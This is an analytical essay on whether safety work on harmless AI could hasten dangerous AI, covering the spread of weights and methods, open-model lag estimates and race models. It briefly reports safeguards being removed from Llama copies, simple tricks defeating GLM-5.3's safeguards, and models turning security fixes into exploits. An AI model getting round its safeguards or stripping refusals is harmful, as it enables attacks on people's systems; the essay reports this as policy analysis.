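# The differential technology argument: whether safety work on a harmless AI could speed up a more dangerous one

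## What the argument says

One common plan for making artificial intelligence safe starts with a harmless system. Developers would build an advanced AI that does no great damage, or secure one that already exists, and use the time gained, and perhaps the system itself, to prepare for a dangerous AI. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) observes that AI companies often defend a version of this plan by arguing that they have to build better systems to learn how to control them. The differential technology argument objects that building the harmless AI may make a dangerous one arrive sooner. The harmless AI's code and methods spread, its success draws competitors, and later projects start from a more advanced point than they otherwise would.

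The name appears in a short comment in an online thread about *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. Kaj Sotala's draft argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is not confined to one kind of problem, would probably end up with the wrong goals even if its makers meant well. The commenter asked what happens after the first AGI. It might become a "singleton", a system with enough control over the world to stop anyone from building a competitor, or it might create another system that becomes one. If it does neither, people wait for the next AGI. The commenter expected the next ones to come "thick and fast" because of arms races, shared or leaked source code and a "rising technological waterline".

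That is nearly all of the original, which the commenter called an outline that needed a lot of filling in. The commenter also pointed out a loophole in which the world might repeat this loop for a long time, with one AGI after another, if singletons are very unlikely. The loophole is narrower than it looks because, as the commenter acknowledged, an AGI could do enormous damage without controlling the world, for instance by outcompeting humans economically.

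### Harmless and disruptive systems

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do. Its alignment is whether it does what people want or, in an early definition by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein that Nielsen quotes, whether it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given time. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. An open-weights model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can run and modify it.

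The comment used "disruptive" loosely, for a class of AIs that is wider than singletons and not necessarily bad. The argument needs a more definite meaning, so here an AI is disruptive if it can cause a large and hard-to-reverse change in the world, including a catastrophe, whether through its own aims or its users'. A non-disruptive or harmless AI is an advanced system that causes no such change, because it is limited, well-behaved or both. A powerful, well-behaved system fits both definitions, because it can cause such a change but doesn't. How to classify it depends on how far people can rely on its good behaviour.

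A narrow scientific tool, such as a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, is harmless because it is limited. In the thread under Sotala's draft, one participant proposed a far stronger tool, a system with no goals and no means of acting that only models the world and makes predictions, and called it clearly beneficial until it falls into malicious hands. Another replied that people equipped with such a predictor would form a process too powerful for them to steer, since they might like the look of a prediction without understanding its details or the harm done by the means. Someone then asked whether a person with Google is already too powerful to steer in that sense. This is a fair challenge to the reply as a general rule, but a search engine is far less powerful than a machine that can forecast the result of any plan. The danger depends on what users can do with the output,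 whether or not the program has goals, so the universal forecaster may be dangerous even though the protein predictor is not.

It is harder to say whether a general assistant that obeys its user is harmless. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI on the current path, lists ways such systems would disrupt civilisation, some of which could happen even if the systems obeyed. Activities that used to be difficult or expensive become trivially easy, which upsets social systems that relied on the difficulty. People come to depend on machines they cannot follow, and their own understanding declines. An obedient assistant is harmless if its capabilities are modest or if it reliably refuses dangerous requests.

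Someone could copy the assistant's weights and train the refusals out. The copy would still be harmless if the assistant was harmless because its capabilities were limited, but if only good behaviour had kept the assistant harmless, the copy would be disruptive, with the same capabilities as before. This has already happened on a small scale. According to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, users cheaply produced versions of Llama, Meta's family of models, without safeguards soon after each release. An assistant's good behaviour therefore does not reliably carry over to copies that other people control.

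### Slowing danger and speeding protection

The argument takes its name from a policy that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed before anyone had a system of this kind to worry about. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, started from the weakness of bans. If a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it. For ozone-destroying chemicals a leaky ban may be good enough, but with nanobots that replicate in the wild a single breach could be the end. What people can influence is the speed at which technologies arrive, and perhaps their order. Bostrom's advice was to hold back the dangerous technologies and hurry the beneficial ones along, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. He called this differential technological development. Vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology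 before many independent powers can attack with it, because a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain. (Bostrom later examined openness in AI development as a subject of its own.)

The same passage, where the principle behind the argument first appeared, also recommends developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early. Bostrom reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that superintelligence would help against the other threats. Nielsen suspects that few people today would classify work on it as protective, and wonders whether people simply base such judgments on whichever danger they are discussing most, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

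Governments already apply something like the policy to energy by favouring low-emission technologies. Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues cite this example in *Differential technology development* and propose influencing the relative timing of other technologies in a similar way. They think the approach may be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technology to ideas. Their "differential intellectual progress" prioritizes intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it, and includes the technological version as a special case. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on differential intellectual progress adds an asymmetry that probably matters more to the argument than anything in Bostrom's passage. Building a friendly AI requires both the ability to build AGI and a theory of how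 to make it friendly, while building an unfriendly one requires only the ability. General progress in AI therefore supplies everything a dangerous project needs but only part of what a safe one needs. A team that builds a harmless AI produces both the ability and the theory, and other people can use the ability without the theory.

All this assumes that somebody can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Brian Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*, borrows the name "Alice's dilemma" for the trouble that discoveries meant to help can also cause massive suffering. Nielsen presses the difficulty with five examples:

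- A nuclear second-strike force deters attack and can also devastate a country.
- A missile shield looks defensive until one notices that it makes a first strike less risky for its owner.
- Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep pace with AI, or give companies and governments a hold over their minds.
- Vaccines protect, but a state can withhold them from an enemy or develop them for its own biological war.
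- Geoengineering might ease climate change, or disrupt the Indian monsoon.

Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain–computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, and others have told him they are "obviously" offensive. Since funders already spend money under this label, Nielsen wants independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds to keep re-examining what deserves it, perhaps with the help of prediction markets and historical surveys. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* starts from the related assumptions that nobody knows how risky a technology is before inventing it and that technologies are dangerous only if invented in certain orders.

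These doubts are a bigger problem for the general policy than for the differential technology argument, which doesn't require a ranking of all technologies. It requires only that AI beyond some level is dangerous and that its arrival can be sped up or delayed. The doubts do apply to whether a harmless AI is itself protective, since Nielsen finds thoughtful people divided on this kind of question.

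### The premises

Filled in, the outline comes to six premises.

1. A harmless AI leaves other people able to build a dangerous one.
2. What went into the harmless AI (code, methods, trained models, know-how) spreads.
3. Its success draws rivals.
4. It raises the technological baseline: the hardware, algorithms, tools, data and know-how from which any new project can start.
5. The dangerous AI therefore comes sooner than it would have.
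6. The time lost costs more than the safety gained.

Premise 1 is hard to deny unless the harmless AI, or whoever controls it, can stop everyone else, and a system with that much power is close to a singleton. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two ways the danger could come late. The first AGI may not be misaligned badly enough to cause a catastrophe, but its more powerful successors may be. Or people may prevent catastrophic misuse for a while, until the systems, the institutions or the people involved change. Nielsen, who calls this the stability problem, argues that an AI that respects human values does nothing to make your enemies' AI respect them, and that tiny teams can often outperform a frontier system a few years after its release.

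Spread, rivalry and a higher baseline are separate routes to an earlier danger, and any one of them is enough if it is strong. A laboratory that keeps all its methods secret may still draw rivals and money into the field when news of its success gets out. A quiet project that attracts no rivals may still raise the baseline if its suppliers sell the chips they developed for it to everyone else. Work done purely for safety can accidentally speed up dangerous AI by the same routes, an effect known as a capabilities externality.

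Premise 5 makes the argument depend on comparing what happens with the extra work to what happens without it, and only one of the two ever happens. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* discusses two replies to this part of the argument. The replaceability reply is that advancing capabilities matters little if others would do the same work shortly afterwards. The overhang reply is that holding back lets unused potential build up, which later causes a sudden jump that catches people unprepared. The post accepts that circumstances might require acceleration but concludes that neither reply is enough to justify it. It argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10 per cent should regard speeding up public progress as obviously bad.

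The wiki page *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes the argument that such work could have unintended consequences, such as more people going into capabilities research and a worse race towards AGI. Its writer considers every argument on the list totally weak, except possibly opportunity cost.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

People can draw quite different conclusions from these premises, and they can easily establish a modest one and then talk as if they had established a drastic one.

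The modest conclusion is that a dangerous AI will follow soon after a harmless one. This requires premise 1 and some reason for followers to catch up quickly. That reason could be spread, rivalry or a higher baseline, but it could also be an ordinary fall in costs unrelated to the harmless project. *Is the cat out of the bag* makes roughly this case. It argues that reaching a new frontier gets more expensive, while matching a given capability afterwards rapidly gets cheaper, so if one group built AGI, others could do the same fairly soon. If so, a harmless AI would not end the problem, but this does not yet give anyone a reason to regret building it.

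A stronger conclusion is that the work itself shortens the time before danger. It requires premise 1, at least one of the three routes, and premise 5. Fast imitation is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a rival that catches up within a year may have used the leader's leaked methods or may have been only a year behind all along. The leader sped up the rival only in the first case.

The drastic conclusion, that safety work on harmless AI does net harm, requires premise 6 as well as the others. A person can accept that harmless AI hastens dangerous AI and still want to build harmless AI, if it makes dangerous AI much easier to survive.

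### An invented timeline

Suppose that by default a harmless AI would arrive in 10 years and a dangerous one in 20. If a group puts extra work into harmless AI, the harmless one arrives in 8 years and the dangerous one in 17.

| | Harmless AI | Dangerous AI | Gap between them | Time before danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | year 10 | year 20 | 10 years | 20 years |
| With extra work | year 8 | year 17 | 9 years | 17 years |

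The gap shrinks by one year and the time left before danger by three. The date of danger is the date of the harmless system plus the gap, so changes to either one add up. Two of the three years are lost because the harmless system arrives two years earlier, and danger would have come in year 18 even if followers had still needed ten years. The third is lost because followers catch up a year faster. If others would have done the extra work almost as soon (replaceability), these losses shrink towards zero.

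The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the dangerous system had arrived in year 19, the gap would have grown from ten years to eleven, but the time before danger would still have fallen by one year. A group that judged itself by its lead over the dangerous system would count this outcome as a success.

The time before danger matters because most preparation can start before a harmless AI exists. Governments can write laws, laboratories can tighten security and theorists can work on alignment from year 0, and in the example all of them lose three years out of twenty. Hiring more people may not make up for the lost years. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes engineers improving a robot factory, who must identify, build and test changes over several rounds. Without technology for dividing up that work, extra staff cannot eliminate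 the time the sequence takes. If a protective measure needs four consecutive steps of four and a half years each, it will be ready in year 18. That is two years before the danger arrives by default, but one year after it arrives with the extra safety work.

Some safety work, such as studying an AGI's source code, has to wait until the AGI exists. For this late work, the gap may be the better measure. *"Endgame safety" for AGI* accepts that such work is important but rejects the inference that people should bring the endgame forward, since it will come sooner or later and they can do the work then. In the example, hurrying leaves nine years for research on the harmless system, whereas waiting would leave ten. Hurrying would help only in a case like the year-19 variant, where the gap widens.

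Losing three years may not be a net harm, because the years before advanced AI carry risks of their own. GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, a 2015 post on the early thinking of the Open Philanthropy Project, gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. It uses a 2008 conference survey in which the median participant put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, with AI accounting for 5 points. The model spreads the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumes that advanced AI, if it goes well, makes these other risks negligible from then on. Each year of speed-up therefore removes about 0.16 of a percentage point of other risk. A three-year speed-up removes about half a point, so it breaks even if it raises the risk from AI from 5 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

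GiveWell's own illustration favours speed. If twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, each lost year adds 0.125 of a point of risk, less than it removes. But the post's author had little confidence in the survey's estimates, and the result depends heavily on how the risk from AI compares with the risk from all other threats. If AI is ten times as risky as all the other threats together, a relative increase of 0.12 per cent in its risk cancels the benefit of a year's speed-up. Tomasik, commenting under the post, put the ratio close to ten and concluded that the model still counted against speeding up AI.

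## How code, models and methods pass from one AI project to the next

An AI project requires ideas, code, data, computing time and many failed experiments, and it produces a file of weights. The argument's second premise is that these things spread. How much this helps a later project depends on what that project obtains. With the weights, its developers can skip nearly all the work, while reading a paper about the earlier project saves them only the search for the idea.

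### What each channel saves a follower

Source code was the only channel the original comment named, but it probably matters less today than it might seem. Software is easy to copy, but training code can't produce a language model without data and chips. Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if everybody had the same algorithms and source code, the remaining differences between projects would come mainly from computing power and data. He expected the release of existing code to have only a small immediate effect, because so much was already public.

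A project that starts from another model's open weights doesn't have to repeat its training run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Most well-known open models are open-weight but not open-source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Such a release gives others all of the model's abilities but little of the knowledge needed to produce them. The weights are enough for people to use the existing model in dangerous ways. They are less help in building a more capable and dangerous successor, although another project can still train them further.

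A published paper spares other researchers the search for an idea, and a small model in Bostrom's notes shows how much that can help. Suppose building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all k ideas with probability p^k. A team of n people has found a given idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−nry), so the team is (q/p)^k times as likely to have found them all.

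Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10 per cent, the team has ten people and there are five ideas. If nobody publishes, the loner's chance is 1 in 100,000 and the team's is about 12 per cent. If four of the five ideas are in the literature, the loner's chance rises to 10 per cent and the team's to 65 per cent. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out chips, a serious omission for today's systems. Its conclusion that publication helps small groups the most, proportionally, still seems right.

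People who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, especially about which approaches failed. A laboratory can forbid them to take files, but it can't make them forget what they learned. Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns among the important ways ideas spread.

A thief can take anything from a training recipe to a finished model without waiting for the developer to publish it. Someone who stole the weights of an unreleased model would not lag behind the developer at all. Models shared with only a limited group can also leak. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

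A follower can also learn from a model without getting its weights. In distillation, developers send large numbers of questions to someone else's model and train their own on the answers. They need only a customer's access and avoid much of the expensive work of producing good examples, but they still need a capable model of their own to train. What they gain depends on what the other model outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, was so far behind at hacking. A plausible reason is that American models tend to refuse hacking requests, so their answers contain little to copy. This is a guess, but if it is right, refusals slow the spread of some of the skills that worry people most.

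Some advantages may not spread in any of these ways. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will dominate in at least one technical area, potentially by training directly on their users' feedback. A competitor without those users couldn't reproduce this advantage from a paper.

The last channel is the bare knowledge that a thing can be done. It saves no engineering, but it tells a follower that one direction is not a dead end, which makes it easier to justify spending money there. Bostrom notes that someone who learns first that an important technology has become feasible can profit by trading on the information, so such knowledge clearly has value. It is also the hardest thing to keep secret, because any product launch gives it away. (It may also draw new rivals into the field, which is a separate premise.)

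### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean, roughly, releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He asks how somewhat more openness would affect two long-run problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that command such systems to use them for the common good.

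Although Bostrom proposed differential technological development, he expects marginal openness to have no more than a modest influence on the speed of AI progress, and he gives the effect little weight. A single laboratory that decides to be more open plausibly speeds up the field. A law or norm that pushed everyone towards openness might not, since firms that can't profit from their ideas have less reason to invest in research. In some economic models, even one altruistic laboratory slows progress by crowding out commercial work. If openness did bring AI sooner, people would have less time to prepare. Safety work would also fall behind other AI research, because safety researchers are likely to share most of their work anyway and so gain less from a general increase in openness. Bostrom's view that the effect on speed is small is an objection to premise 5 if the premise rests on published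 code alone.

Bostrom worries more about the leader's margin. When everyone has the same algorithms, that margin shrinks, and more projects can build something close to the best AI. He supposes that part of the work of controlling an AI has to wait until the rest of the system is finished, and that this part takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken by a less careful project if it stopped to do it.

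The same holds for safety measures that cost performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can afford to run the safe version, perhaps as a stopgap until better methods exist. The number of competitors matters as well, because one reckless team is enough. If each competitor independently has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent with three competitors and 88 per cent with twenty. (The percentages are only an illustration; Bostrom makes the point without numbers.)

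Openness also makes it less likely that a small group monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the stated motives for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepts this advantage but doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check. Nothing guarantees that they would act in people's interests, and if different laboratories build on the same code, their systems may all contain the same flaw. This is a problem for a plan that starts with a harmless AI, because an undiscovered fault in the first system would spread with its code and methods. Coordination would also be harder with many independent holders of advanced AI if some new technology favoured attack over defence.

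Bostrom argues in favour of openness that outsiders may improve safety more than they improve performance. Developers get frequent, objective feedback about what their system can do, but they can easily fool themselves about whether it is safe, so an outside view is more useful for judging safety. Outsiders may also care more than a company's own staff about safety, which benefits everybody. He adds that the reverse may hold for an exceptionally conscientious group, but that most groups will believe they are exceptionally conscientious.

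His verdict therefore depends on what a project is open about:

| Openness about | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Risky in the late stages, cheaper early on | Narrows the leader's margin |
| Data | Much like code | Often useful for only one application, and may raise privacy problems |
| Safety methods and risks | Good, if little else leaks out with them | Everyone can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
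| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Helps society prepare, but may intensify the race |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |

Releasing code long before AI becomes dangerous may do little harm, because the code would probably have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could share its work openly at first and stop later. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its openness is no longer a credible promise to share the benefits, and that promise was one of the main reasons for being open.

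### How far behind the followers are

Bostrom's argument depends on how far ahead the leader is, for which he had no figures. Several groups now measure something close to this by taking a follower's test score and finding the date when the leading models had similar scores.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. This rule is lenient because the open model has to score higher in only 5 per cent of the statistical resamplings. They also tried a stricter version in which the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the other model's.

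The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese models with American ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, in July (CAISI, 2026). The strongest open models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so this comparison largely overlaps with comparing open and closed models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on computer attacks. Its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* include 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. An attack on one of the networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to cyber skills.

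Three more estimates use other measures. Mozilla fitted a trend to data on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

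| Estimate | Follower | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
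| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | General | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models | Public benchmarks; private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months; 8 to 10 months |

Nearly all the lags fall between three and ten months. The exact number hardly matters for premise 2, because all of these lags are short compared with the timescale of laws or research programmes.

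The evidence is mixed on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's average rose from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four months in early 2026. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If that continued, the gap would close. The study that separates public from private benchmarks found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

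### What a benchmark lag misses

Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models do this more aggressively. The table's last row therefore gives two figures for the lag, four to six months on public questions and possibly eight to ten months on questions that nobody could practise. On a furniture-assembly test of spatial reasoning listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind.

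The estimates also cover only models that the public can use or that outsiders have tested widely. Closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best systems for safety or commercial reasons, so the true gap to the frontier is probably larger than the table shows.

An average can hide large differences between tasks. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had passed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what a user sees on a web page. It concluded that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported tests on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its choice on the target,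 while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The average is usually the better guide to a model's skill, but an attacker who can try ten times cares about the best attempt.

Benchmarks can also mislead about usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, although it came out when the measured gap between open models and the frontier was smallest. They think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. If they are right, open models matter more now than when that gap was smallest.

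The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model appeared in those 29 days. Figures for release day therefore understate how far open models trail between releases.

For the differential technology argument, the largest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show whether a follower four months behind the leader is copying it or working independently. If the leader stopped, a follower that relied on the leader's papers and outputs would soon slow down, whereas an independent one would take the lead after about four months. None of the estimates in the table distinguish these cases, so they don't settle how long a leader could spend on safety without losing its lead.

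The leader's closest rivals are other closed laboratories, so its real margin is its lead over them, not its lead over open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored 155.3 and 155.9 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later and scored 156.6. None of the three had published weights. A leader in that position would have risked losing its place by spending Bostrom's six months on safety, even if there had been no open models.

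### The falling cost of an old frontier

Short lags matter more because catching up costs less than leading. *Is the cat out of the bag* describes how the cost of building a leading AI model rises while the cost of matching an existing one falls. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, found the same pattern in 2024.

Epoch AI's data on individual models fit this pattern. It estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. By the end of 2024 DeepSeek-V3 had a higher score on the index with less than a sixth of that computation. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5, then less than six months old, with about a eleventh of the computation. Meanwhile the largest training runs grew. Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 24 times its figure for GPT-4. It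 labels the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and such figures generally leave out the failed experiments, which is where a follower may save the most. (How much of the saving comes from better algorithms is a matter for the premise about the technological baseline.)

Running the models gets cheaper too. AISI paid roughly $85 for one long attempt at a simulated network with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At list prices, the same attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model made less progress. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and open models then make those tasks cheap.

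Models also pass from the followers back to the leader's country, where other firms build on them. Airbnb, for example, relies on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, described Qwen in 2025 as good, fast and cheap. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

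### Holding things back

A safety-minded developer can reply that it could keep its work from spreading. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, decided to keep its new research private unless it specifically chose to publish a result. One reason Nate Soares, then its director, gave was that researchers think more freely if they don't have to worry in advance whether an idea will be safe to share.

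Anthropic, which builds frontier models, has a narrower policy. It wrote in 2023 that it publishes safety research but generally does not publish its capabilities work, because it does not want to speed up progress on capabilities. Others can still learn from its products, since customers can train on a model's outputs and competitors can see what the model can do.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attack programs from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had anything comparable. The head start lasted about four months, until Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano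 and colleagues consider similarly strong at building attacks. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

Fasano and colleagues wrote this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and there is some doubt about the equivalence. Barry judges that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If he is counting back from its release in August, the model matches what closed laboratories had before Mythos Preview, and the head start had not yet run out. The danger is real either way, because researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities during a head start therefore protects people only if the fixes reach their machines in time.

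Secrecy also hinders safety research. AISI notes that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, need access to a model's weights. Outsiders can't check results that a laboratory keeps to itself, and by Bostrom's reasoning, outside checks are most valuable in safety work. Secretive employers may also find it harder to hire able young researchers, who want to publish and build a reputation.

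Developers can reduce these drawbacks without publishing everything by letting selected outsiders examine a model closely. In the assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which the developers do not offer to the public. Independent academics gain much less from such arrangements, since they may lack the contacts and clearance.

The short lags show that withholding a model doesn't contain its capabilities for long, but it still gives defenders more time than publishing would. Had Anthropic published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had them in April, so withholding them gave defenders however many months it took others to build an equivalent. AISI also treats the lag as preparation time. Nobody has a comparable figure for papers and methods, because nobody knows how fast the followers would have moved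 with them. The gain from withholding them might be several months or, if competitors were about to find the same ideas, close to nothing.

Publishing a dangerous model's weights is also harder to correct than withholding a harmless model's. A developer can still publish a closed model if it later decides the model is harmless, but if it discovers a danger after publishing the weights, it can't recall the copies, monitor their use or repair their safeguards.

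## Whether one project's success draws others into a race

A laboratory can withhold its weights, code and papers, but it can't easily hide a successful product, and competitors may react to the success alone. People use the word "race" for several different reactions. New organisations may enter the field. Those already in it may work faster, by spending more or by moving staff over from other projects. They may also take less care, for instance by shortening the tests before a release. More entrants and faster work bring the next system forward, which is what premise 3 requires. Less care makes that system more dangerous, whatever its date. (Skipping tests also saves time, so one decision can have both effects.)

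The best-known model of an AI race is about care, and it contains no dates at all.

### A race that rewards carelessness

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
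3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions hold a team back.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, because precautions can never lower a team's score by more than one point. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

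Suppose that e = 1, µ = 2 and the teams know one another's capabilities, which are 1.5 for the leader and 1.1 for the runner-up. Losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it would drop nearly every precaution if that let it win, which would give it a score of about 1.1. The leader has to match that score, so its safety level can be only 0.4. It wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If a third team with a capability of 1.4 enters, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent, even though the newcomer doesn't win. A newcomer with a capability below 1.1 would leave the chance of disaster at 60 per cent.

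Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the change makes it ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). With e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams choose complete safety, while five choose a safety level of 0.4.

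The model's formulas give these average risks of disaster for the same e and µ:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to having no such knowledge, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build. A working harmless AI would reduce that ignorance, so under the model it could make the race more dangerous even if nobody new entered.

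Reducing enmity between teams (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk with five fully informed teams from 67 to 45 per cent. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. When the importance of skill (µ) is 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

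All this is about the harm competition does once it exists. The model fixes the number of teams at the start, so it can't show whether one team's success attracts new ones. It also doesn't include when AI arrives, so it can't show whether AI would arrive sooner.

### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

One might expect a large enough danger to slow everybody down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not, at least once a race is under way. His model, which he first circulated in December 2025, has two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. The prize is V, deployment costs I, and the AGI is aligned with probability π. If it is misaligned, both players suffer damage D. The player who deploys second gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

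- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The damage is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

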